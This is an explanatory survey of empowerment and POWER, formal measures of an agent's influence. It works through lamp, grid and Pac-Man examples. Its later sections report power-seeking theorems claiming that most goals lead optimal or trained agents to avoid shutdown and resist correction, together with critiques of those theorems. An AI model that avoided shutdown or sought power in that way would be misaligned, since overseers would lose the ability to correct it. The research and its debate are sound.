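Suppose the lamp's top switch is fixed, and the bottom switch fails one time in ten, leaving the lamp in the wrong state. As with the friend who misreports one coin toss in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's state remain whichever position the agent chooses. By symmetry, the agent transmits the most information by choosing both positions equally often, which gives the lamp's state an entropy of 1 bit. The agent's empowerment is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

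This number means that someone signalling with the lamp on 1,000 evenings could convey about 530 bits almost without error. It differs from the success rate, which is 90%. Empowerment also falls faster than Dahl's $M$ as the switch becomes less reliable. $M$ is 0.8 for this switch. If the switch fails four times in ten, $M$ is still 0.2, but empowerment drops to 0.03 bits. When influence is this weak, halving $M$ cuts empowerment by about three quarters.

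Suppose instead that the switch fails only when the agent tries to turn the lamp on, and always works for turning it off. Symmetry no longer gives the answer, but the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm* finds it numerically:

1. Give every action $a$ the same probability $p(a)$. Other starting values also work, but none may be zero, because the algorithm can never raise a probability from zero.
2. Compute the average distribution of outcomes, $q(o)=\sum_a p(a)P(o\mid a)$.
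3. For each action, compute how far its own outcomes depart from that average: $d(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\log_2\frac{P(o\mid a)}{q(o)}$.
4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$ stops changing. Its final value is the empowerment.

In the first round, $d$ is 0.65 for "on" and 0.86 for "off". Turning the lamp off has the more distinctive effect, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.536. It settles near 0.544, where $d$ is 0.76 for both actions. The agent's empowerment is therefore 0.76 bits.

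### The lamp in bits

With a reliable bottom switch, the agent's empowerment over the lamp depends on the top switch and on what counts as the output.

| Top switch | Output | Empowerment | Can the agent choose light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | Lamp | 1 bit | Yes |
| Coin toss, never seen | Lamp | 0 bits | No |
| Coin toss, seen before acting | Lamp | 1 bit | Yes |
| Coin toss, seen only afterwards | Lamp and top switch | 1 bit | No |

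If the top switch is fixed, the agent can bring about two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If a coin flip sets the switch and the agent never looks, the lamp carries no information about the agent's choice, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

The second and third rows differ only in when the averaging takes place. An agent that can't see the top switch faces a single channel, averaged over both positions, and that channel has no capacity. An agent that sees the switch first faces a perfect 1-bit channel in either position, so its average empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment computed with no knowledge of the world's state is at most the average empowerment given partial knowledge, which is at most the average given full knowledge.

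In the last row, the agent acts blind but later sees both the lamp and the top switch. Writing $A$ for its action, $L$ for the lamp and $T$ for the top switch,

$$I(A;L,T)=I(A;T)+I(A;L\mid T)=0+1=1\text{ bit}.$$

For example, if the lamp is lit and the top switch is down, the bottom switch must be up. The observation reveals what the agent did, but the agent still had only an even chance of lighting the lamp. It chose only which position of the top switch would light the lamp, because the lamp is lit exactly when the two switches are in opposite positions.

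If the agent learns the top switch's position before acting, it can choose the action that gives the outcome it wants, whereas learning the position afterwards only lets it work out which action it took. This difference matters little in communications engineering, where a message gets through as long as the receiver can decode it, but it is crucial for someone who wants to see the stairs. High empowerment therefore does not show that an agent can get a particular outcome. Zero empowerment is more informative, because it means that the odds of each outcome are the same whichever fixed sequence of actions the agent chooses. Even then, the agent may be able to change those odds by reacting to what it sees.

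### From fixed sequences to policies that react

Suppose the top switch is stuck in a position the agent doesn't know, equally likely to be up or down, and the output is whether the lamp is lit on the second evening. Under any fixed plan, the lamp has an even chance of being lit that evening, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits. But an agent that has seen the lamp on the first evening can choose whether it is lit on the second, which gives 1 bit.

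In the original, *open-loop* definition, the agent commits to all its actions in advance. *Closed-loop* empowerment lets later actions depend on earlier observations. One way to compute it is to use whole policies as the channel's inputs, but there are quickly too many to list. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 8 fixed three-step action sequences and 128 deterministic three-step policies.

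Another approach keeps the actions as inputs and measures their influence step by step. Ordinary mutual information between all the actions and all the observations can overstate this influence, because it also includes the observations' influence on the actions. For example, if a screen shows a new coin toss each round and an agent's next action always copies that toss, the actions and observations share 9 bits after ten rounds, although the actions never affected the screen.

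*Directed information* leaves out this reverse influence. Suppose the agent chooses $A_t$ before seeing $O_t$. Let $A_{\le t}$ stand for all its actions up to and including time $t$, and $O_{<t}$ for all its observations before that time. Over $T$ steps, the directed information from actions to observations is

$$I(A\to O)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{\le t};\,O_t\mid O_{<t}).$$

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the newest observation, beyond what the earlier observations provide. For the agent that copies the screen, every term is zero because no action provides information about the next toss. All 9 bits flow from observations to actions, an influence that Abel and colleagues call plasticity.

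*Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Marko in the 1960s and its present form to Massey in 1990. Information theorists use it mainly to find the capacity of channels with feedback, in which the sender sees what has come out so far. An agent watching the results of its actions is in the sender's position. *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) introduced directed information to the study of empowerment and gave an example in which feedback increases empowerment. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while greatly increasing the computation. With the stuck switch, however, feedback takes the agent from no influence over the second evening to complete control of it.

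Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a person's empowerment as the maximum directed information from the person's actions to the states that follow. It is at most $T\log_2|\mathcal A|$ bits over $T$ steps, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, so someone with two actions available at each step has at most 10 bits over 10 steps. In their setting, the person shares the environment with a robot, and the channel from the person's actions to later states includes the robot's policy, so a change in the robot's behavior can change the person's empowerment.

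Their output is the whole sequence of states, which also affects the result. If the output for the stuck switch includes the lamp's state on both evenings, even an agent with a fixed plan has 1 bit of empowerment, because it can choose whether the lamp changes between evenings, but not its final state. To measure influence over the second evening alone, we still need to treat whole policies as inputs.

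### Potential and realised influence

Klyubin and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does". An agent that sees the top switch and lights the lamp every evening has an empowerment of 1 bit, because it could have left the lamp dark. Since the lamp is always lit, its state has zero entropy and conveys no information about the agent. Realised information measures how much the agent's behaviour varies, so it may be zero for an agent that steadily achieves a single goal.

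*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using *skills*, which are policies an agent can switch between. Let $Z$ be the skill in use and $S_+$ the state at a random later time. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how late that time tends to be. *Effective empowerment* is the information $I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$ that a particular set of skills achieves from a starting state $s_0$. *Potential empowerment* is the largest value any set of skills could achieve from $s_0$.

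Maximising potential empowerment leads to different behaviour from maximising effective empowerment. On a hill that is easier to descend than to climb, an agent that seeks states with high potential empowerment goes to the top, where many routes are open to it, and stays there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment runs down the hill, taking a different route for each skill. Ji and colleagues point out that popular skill-learning methods in reinforcement learning maximise only effective empowerment.

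### What counts as the output

Klyubin and colleagues measured influence only over what the agent itself perceives. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the result doesn't know about this control. What the agent perceives also determines which actions count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if the agent perceives only the visible page, but not if it also feels the hand move.

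One of their experiments shows how much empowerment depends on the sensor. An agent on an endless grid could take four steps, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 nearby points had the strongest signal from a central source. Simulated evolution chose the layout of those points to maximise empowerment. At the source, the best sensor gave 4.32 bits, which is $\log_2 20$, so the agent could bring about every possible reading. At the farthest place they tried, the best sensor gave 2.81 bits, equivalent to about seven readings. Only the agent's influence over its readings varied. It could reach 41 squares from anywhere on the grid, so its empowerment over its actual position was always 5.36 bits.

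*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of empowerment by their output. *Observation empowerment* concerns what the agent will observe, *state empowerment* the state of the world, and *interface empowerment* the conditions in the world that determine what the agent can sense, such as line of sight or permission to open a file.

Suppose a tenant can turn the stairwell lamp on or off from inside their flat and can open or shut the door to the stairs. They can bring about four states, which gives 2 bits of state empowerment. With the door shut, they can't see whether the lamp is on, so they can bring about only three different views, which gives 1.58 bits of observation empowerment. Their interface empowerment is 1 bit, because they control whether the door is open.

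Csaky proves that observation empowerment cannot exceed state empowerment if the sensor's settings are fixed. An agent that can change those settings can produce new readings without changing anything else in the world, for example by switching a camera from colour to black and white. To exclude such cases, Csaky defines a narrower kind of control over observations that counts only influence that passes through the state of the world.

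Interface empowerment matters when an agent must act before it can learn something. If the tenant's door is stuck shut, no policy lets them check the lamp. More generally, Csaky proves that an agent with no interface empowerment can't become certain of a fact if certainty requires particular sensing conditions that do not currently hold and will not arise by themselves. State empowerment has its own weakness, since it fully counts control over things that serve no goal.

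A modeller can also restrict the output to part of the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a matrix that selects the state components each agent seeks to control.

Empowerment can be infinite when outputs are continuous. If an agent can set a dial to any position and read it perfectly, the dial can carry unlimited information. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, therefore require anyone reporting empowerment to state the resolution or the amount of sensor noise. An agent that can read the dial to a hundredth of its range has about 6.6 bits of empowerment, and one that can read it to a thousandth has about 10.

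*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) instead uses the logarithm of the volume of reachable states. This quantity is usually finite, but its value depends on the units. Changing from metres to centimetres adds about 6.6 bits for each dimension of space, so only differences in this quantity between states are meaningful.

### Horizons and budgets

The number of steps $n$ also affects which states look powerful. On an empty ten-by-ten grid, a robot can reach any square from any other within 18 steps. Beyond that horizon every square gives $\log_2 100\approx6.64$ bits, and empowerment no longer distinguishes the middle from a corner. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found nearly uniform values at 32 steps in their own grid. They propose a discounted sum over many horizons,

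$$\mathcal E_\lambda(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda^{k-1}\mathcal E_k(s),\qquad 0<\lambda\le1.$$

The short-horizon terms preserve the difference between the middle and a corner, and the long-horizon terms capture slower effects. Choosing $\lambda$ replaces choosing a single horizon.

A horizon can also be too short to show that the order of actions matters. Tsiokos compared two versions of a simulated world in which an agent moves around a ring. In one version, the effect of a move depends on an alternating phase, so going left and then right can lead somewhere different from going right and then left. With a horizon of one step, the median empowerment was 1.05 bits in both versions. With two steps, it was 1.66 bits where order mattered and 1.12 bits where it did not. In the version where order did not matter, it fell to 1.07 bits at five steps. A longer horizon doesn't always give the agent more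 influence over the final state, because noise can blur the effects of earlier actions.

For vehicles that must avoid obstacles, Daubt and Redder recommend a horizon equal to the time needed to stop from full speed. If the horizon is much longer, every sampled path may end in a collision, and if it is very short, the paths reveal little about what lies ahead.

Empowerment normally ignores the resources that actions use. The simplest way to include them is to remove the action sequences that an agent doesn't have enough resources to complete. Tsiokos does this by allowing only sequences whose total resource use fits the agent's starting budget. If a robot on the open grid has enough charge for two moves, and staying put uses none, it can reach 13 squares in five steps instead of 61, and its empowerment falls from 5.93 to 3.70 bits. This rule can misjudge agents that can recharge along the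 way.

Takahashi and Hayashi limit the average cost instead:

$$\mathcal E(B)=\max_{p:\ \mathbb E[c(A)]\le B} I(A;O),$$

where $c(A)$ is the energy that the actions use and $B$ is the budget in joules. Suppose the top switch is fixed, flipping the bottom switch costs 1 joule and leaving it alone costs nothing. With an average of half a joule per evening, the agent can flip the switch half the time and reach the full 1 bit. With a tenth of a joule, it can flip the switch one evening in ten, which gives 0.47 bits.

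Dividing bits by joules is misleading here because the ratio grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. It is 2 bits per joule at the larger budget, 4.7 at the smaller, and more than 8 at a hundredth of a joule. An agent that hardly ever acts would thus seem the most efficient. Takahashi and Hayashi warn that such ratios are sensitive to actions that use almost no energy, and recommend reporting empowerment for a range of budgets.

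### Empowerment as a distance

Researchers had long suspected that states with high empowerment are in some sense central. Ji and colleagues prove that they are, if distance means distance between probability distributions. Let $\mathcal P(s_0)$ contain every distribution over future states that some policy can produce from $s_0$. Potential empowerment is then

$$\mathcal E_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_q\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

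$D$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes as $d(a)$. The formula finds the distribution $q$ whose greatest divergence from any distribution the agent can bring about is as small as possible. This $q$ is the centre of the set $\mathcal P(s_0)$, and that greatest divergence is the set's radius, which equals the empowerment. For the reliable lamp, the centre is an even chance of light, and certain light and certain darkness are each 1 bit away. For the switch that sometimes fails to turn the lamp on, the centre is a 41% chance of light, and both actions are 0.76 bits away.

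Whether a state is central in this sense can depend on more than the agent's location. In one of Ji and colleagues' simulations, an agent can enter part of a grid only if it carries a key. An agent seeking high potential empowerment first fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the grid.

They also express empowerment in terms of the number of attempts needed to reach a state. Suppose an agent has eight skills, each of which always leads to a different state. It needs eight attempts on average to reach a given state if it picks a skill at random each time, but only one if it commits to the right skill. The difference in logarithms, $\log_2 8-\log_2 1=3$ bits, is the agent's empowerment. Doorways can have high empowerment partly because an agent standing in one can quickly reach either room by committing to a direction. In a simulation of two rooms joined by a door, the centres of the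 rooms also scored highly when $\gamma$ was 0.5, but the highest values followed the door when $\gamma$ was 0.95.

Salge and colleagues conjectured that seeking empowerment helps AI systems with a wide range of later tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for worlds with finitely many states. Their agent learns a set of skills, then receives a random reward function and uses the skill with the highest expected reward. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and, in the simplest case, variance equal to the number of states. The agent's average reward is then at least about half of $I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$, measured with natural logarithms. For a world with two final states, lamp lit and lamp dark, this lower bound is 0.34 and the true average is 0.80.

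However, the state with the higher empowerment isn't always the better place to wait for a task. Ji and colleagues compare a state that offers two clearly separate outcomes with one that offers three less reliable ones. Suppose that in the first state an agent can bring about either outcome with certainty, while in the second it gets the outcome it aims for 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66, but with random rewards of this kind, the agent earns about 5% more on average from the second.

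In continuous worlds, even the lower bound fails. Ji and colleagues show that an agent can have unlimited empowerment while all its skills lead to nearly the same place, so they all earn almost the same reward if the reward varies smoothly. A heating dial with a million distinguishable settings between 20 and 20.1 degrees gives about 20 bits of empowerment, but people in the room would not feel the difference between settings. The bound also depends on treating all states alike. If rewards vary mainly along dimensions that the agent's skills do not affect, its empowerment can be arbitrarily large while choosing among those skills brings almost no benefit.

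## Power as the average value an optimal agent can reach

Ji and colleagues' comparison of two reliable outcomes with three unreliable ones showed that a state with higher empowerment can be a worse place to wait for an unknown task. Another approach measures readiness for unknown tasks directly, by averaging how well an optimal agent could do from its present state across many randomly drawn goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of this kind for MDPs, starting from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

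### From average optimal value to POWER

Let a goal be a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number, and let $\mathcal D$ be a probability distribution over reward functions. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted sum of rewards that an optimal agent can expect from state $s$. Its average over goals is

$$V^*_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

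Here the agent learns its goal before it chooses a policy, so it can use a different policy for each reward function. This order makes options valuable. If the agent had to commit to a policy first, having three outcomes to choose from would give it no more expected reward than having one, when all three rewards came from the same distribution.

Turner and colleagues found two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. It also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards average one half, an agent stuck in a single state forever scores 5 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 50 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, though it has no control in either case. They therefore subtract the present reward and rescale the rest:

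$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Future rewards enter the optimal value with weights $\gamma,\gamma^2,\gamma^3,\dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front divides by this total, so POWER is the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can achieve, averaged over goals. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, and the stuck agent's POWER is one half at every $\gamma$.

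### Counting outcomes

Suppose the agent can move from $s$ to any of $k$ absorbing states, which are states it can never leave. Each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the state with the highest reward and collects that reward at every later step, so POWER is the expected maximum of $k$ draws. The probability that all $k$ draws are below $x$ is $x^k$, which gives

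$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\int_0^1(1-x^k)\,dx=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

| Absorbing states in reach | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 bits |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 bits |

An agent with only one possible outcome has no choice, yet its POWER is one half, because that outcome's value under a random goal is one half on average. Increasing the number of outcomes from one to three adds 0.25, while increasing it from three to a hundred adds only 0.24, since an agent with three options can usually find one it likes fairly well.

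These figures depend on the uniform distribution. If each state is instead worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, POWER is $1-0.99^k$, which is 0.010 for one outcome and 0.030 for three, so tripling the options nearly triples POWER when goals are this hard to satisfy.

POWER can differ between two versions of the stairwell lamp that both have an empowerment of 1 bit. In both versions, a coin flip sets the top switch every evening, and the reward depends on both the lamp and the top switch, so there are four possible outcomes. An agent that sees the top switch before acting can choose the better of two outcomes every evening, and its POWER is 0.67. If it sees the switch only afterwards, each of its actions leads to one of two outcomes at random, and its POWER is about 0.62. If the reward depends only on whether the lamp is lit, POWER is 0.67 for the first agent and 0.50 for the second,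 which then does no better than an agent with no choice.

The measure also reflects how often an agent can obtain an outcome. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, but must return after each visit. Its POWER is close to 2/3 when $\gamma$ is small and falls towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because later rewards count for more and the agent can spend only half its time in the neighbouring state. If it could stay in either state, its POWER would be 2/3 at every $\gamma$.

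A patient agent's POWER changes substantially only when it takes a step that is hard to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, for example, crossing a room in one step changes POWER by at most 0.01 if the agent can be sure of crossing back in one step.

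They also argue that POWER suits MDPs better than $n$-step empowerment, which needs an arbitrary horizon and doesn't account for what happens on the way. An agent that can choose its midpoint and destination independently has more control than one whose midpoint fixes its destination, even if both can reach the same final states. POWER reflects this difference because the agent may receive reward at the midpoint. They acknowledge that empowerment over whole paths would reflect it too.

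### Why the larger set of options usually wins

No state has high POWER under every distribution over reward functions. If the agent is certain to want only shutdown, for example, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the POWER of states across the different ways of assigning the same rewards to them.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, in any of the six possible orders.

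| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Going right is optimal in four of the six cases. This holds for any three distinct values. For every assignment that makes the ghost best, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best.

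In the general argument, each policy is represented by a record of how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. Let $F(s)$ be the set of these records for all policies starting from $s$. A policy's value is the sum over states of discounted visits times reward, so the optimal value $v_r(F(s))$ under rewards $r$ is the highest such sum in the set. Turner and colleagues say that $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$ if some swap $\varphi$, which exchanges certain pairs of states and leaves the others unchanged, turns every record in $F(s')$ into a record in $F(s)$. In the Pac-Man example, exchanging ghost and cherry turns the only option on the left into one of the two on the right.

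Take any rewards $r$ under which the smaller set is better, and let $\varphi r$ be the same rewards with the paired states' values exchanged. Then

$$v_{\varphi r}(F(s))\;\ge\; v_r(F(s'))\;>\;v_r(F(s))\;\ge\; v_{\varphi r}(F(s')).$$

The first inequality holds because $F(s)$ contains the copy of $F(s')$, which has the same value under $\varphi r$ as $F(s')$ has under $r$. The middle inequality is the assumption. The last holds because the copy has the same value under $r$ as $F(s')$ has under $\varphi r$. So $F(s)$ has a higher value than $F(s')$ under $\varphi r$. Since $\varphi$ sends different reward functions to different reward functions, each case in which $s'$ has the higher value is paired with a different case in which $s$ does. Among all permutations of the rewards, $s$ therefore has the higher value at least as often as $s'$.

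The same reasoning applies to POWER when we permute a whole distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues write $f_1\ge_{\text{most}}f_2$ if, for every distribution in some class, at least as many of its permutations make $f_1$ strictly larger as make it strictly smaller. With this definition they prove three main results:

- If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most permutations.
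- If one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most permutations. The agent must have no other way into either region.
- If the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, then for most permutations it does not settle permanently in any given single state, provided it could settle in another.

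The last result has implications for shutdown. A robot that tends not to settle in the exact centre of a room may still pass through the centre, but no agent can pass through a state it can never leave. If shutdown is such a state, most permutations make it optimal never to shut down.

An optimal agent may still move to a state with less POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can move to a state from which it can reach three final outcomes, or to a state from which it can reach only two of those three. With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of these states is 3/4 and 2/3, but a very patient agent moves to the less powerful state two times in three, because going through the other state is a detour unless the agent wants the third outcome.

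The theorems assume a finite MDP whose state the agent fully observes, rewards that attach to states, and an agent that acts optimally. They also require the copy to be exact. If Pac-Man's escape to the right fails one time in a hundred, no option on the right is a copy of certain death, so the theorems no longer apply. The count in the table is still four out of six, which shows that the symmetry is sufficient for the tendency but not necessary. "Most" also gives every permutation the same weight, and the dispute over the theorems is largely about this assumption.

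### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

You don't have the power to win the lottery just because some policy has you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would actually adopt. In their example, turning left leads to two easy-to-reach outcomes. Turning right leads to three, but two of them each require one particular action out of an enormous number. With uniformly distributed rewards, turning right gives an optimal agent more POWER (0.75 versus 0.67), while turning left gives more to an agent that can't find the two special actions (0.67 versus 0.50).

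This version can also detect the scrambled television remote. With three channels and uniform rewards, a viewer who knows the buttons scores 0.75. If every button selects a wrong channel and the viewer keeps trusting the labels, the score drops to 0.375, worse than having no choice.

Turner and Tadepalli generalise the theorems in a similar spirit. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a utility function, and chooses an outcome, perhaps at random. Let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the outcome lies in a set $A$. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\varphi$ such that, for every $\theta$,

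$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\ \Rightarrow\ p(A\mid\varphi\theta)<p(B\mid\varphi\theta).$$

The same pairing argument then applies without assuming optimality. If $n$ different permutations each redirect the procedure from $A$ to $B$ and never produce the same parameter twice, at least $n$ times as many parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$. So $B$ is favoured in at least $n/(n+1)$ of the cases where either set is strictly favoured. For Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, which gives the two thirds in the table.

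Many procedures pass this test. An agent that minimises utility avoids the ghost in four of the six cases, as does one that maximises it. An agent that chooses outcomes with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{utility}}$ survives with a probability of at least 0.993 in four cases and 0.007 in the other two. An agent that picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two cases and has an even chance in the other four. A procedure that always goes left isn't retargetable, because changing its parameter doesn't affect what it does.

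The tendency depends on what the permutations exchange. In the opening scene of the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose that every other action is fatal. If the agent values actions themselves, four fifths of the permutations favour a fatal action, so the counting argument predicts death. The same argument predicts survival if the agent values final outcomes, because the ladder leads to far more of them and most permutations therefore favour it.

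Turner and Tadepalli argue that learning methods become more retargetable as they improve. The learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so rewards for things outside that room can't redirect it there. A method that can explore three more rooms can collect either a key in the first room or a sword further on. If the key has the higher reward, swapping the two rewards sends the agent out of the room. They speculate that sufficiently capable methods will, for most settings of the reward, train agents that seek power in the real world.

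In the dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that, since most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". Turner and colleagues had earlier been more cautious, noting that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The stronger conclusion requires assuming that the goals of real agents resemble a random draw from the permutations.

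### Which goals does training produce?

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain things, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power may help most goals, that most intelligent agents may pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Someone who would find money useful may still refuse to rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad holds that the case for AI catastrophe needs the third claim and that the theorems fall well short of proving it.

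The main reason is that the number of permutations of an agent's values that favour an outcome doesn't show how likely the agent is to have those values. Suppose someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder as options produces many more permutations that favour crime without making a crime any more likely. Thorstad argues that an AI system trained in reasonably well-chosen environments is in a similar position, because the number of harmful outcomes it could cause plays no part in forming its values. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the critique, adds that the relevant question is what happens given the choices designers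 will make, which the theorems leave out.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The example of the old lady partly supports them, because the helper's values are more than luck only if something in the helper's upbringing reliably produced them. Whether training does the same for AI systems is an empirical question, and we can't settle it by counting reward functions.

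Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theorem. They consider the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are in this set. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

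Suppose the agent enters an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Swapping rewards among unfamiliar states doesn't change its behaviour in training, so the resulting reward function stays in the set. Krakovna and Kramar assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. If $\gamma$ is high enough, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward exceeds that of each of these other states. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one of them makes it optimal to carry on.

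With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For 99 states, that is at least 99%. The requirement on $\gamma$ can be mild. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent can stay in a state after reaching it, any state within 22 steps meets the requirement.

This answers the complaint that the theorems ignore training altogether, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that every compatible goal is equally likely, and they list both among the simplifications they would like later work to relax. The compatible goals include every possible assignment of rewards to unfamiliar states, however arbitrary. Yet both goals in their CoinRun example concern features, a coin and the end of a level, that carry over from familiar states to new ones. If training teaches an agent to value features, then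 what it wants in a new situation depends on which features it learned. Exchanging rewards state by state ignores this. An agent in an unfamiliar building would still value what it had learned to value, whether that was following instructions or finishing its task regardless of the consequences.

A trained agent's goal may also differ from the reward used to train it. Turner and Tadepalli note, citing later work by Turner, that reward modifies a network during training but does not ensure that the network will pursue reward in other situations. Their theorem can allow for this, because $\theta$ may be any setting of the training process. But applying the theorem then requires showing that permuting the reward would redirect the trained agent's behaviour. They showed this for simple procedures and only conjectured it for advanced ones.

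Thorstad also offers evidence from language models. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. This shows that a model can recognise an absurd reading of a goal, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do over a long task when nobody asks it about the absurd plan.

### How much is true of every distribution of goals

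Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much can be said about power with almost no assumptions about goals. The agents face finite decision trees and maximise expected utility over final outcomes, not a discounted sum of rewards. A *random agent* has utilities drawn from any distribution that treats outcomes symmetrically, excludes no utility function in advance and gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes. Each position in the tree corresponds to a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there.

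A random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. If the smaller set of lotteries also lies strictly inside the larger one, so that the agent can improve on every lottery in the smaller set in every direction, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. Turner and colleagues use a looser comparison, in which the larger set need only contain a relabelled copy of the smaller. Under that comparison, the agent is only guaranteed to be at least as likely to choose the larger set.

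Most pairs of positions don't stand in any of these relations, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can cover the remaining pairs. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto an outcome, which leaves the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise an outcome's probability to 3/5, which leaves 1/5 for each of the others.

| Utilities of the three outcomes | Veto | Boost |
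|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Independent and uniform (average) | 0.625 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto because it mainly wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the boost. Permuting the utilities doesn't change either agent's preference, so no ranking can hold for both kinds of agent. POWER avoids the problem by fixing a reward distribution. With uniform rewards the veto has slightly more POWER, but we can infer little from this about agents whose goals come from another source. The objection that POWER depends on the reward distribution is therefore correct, and no other formula would remove the dependence.

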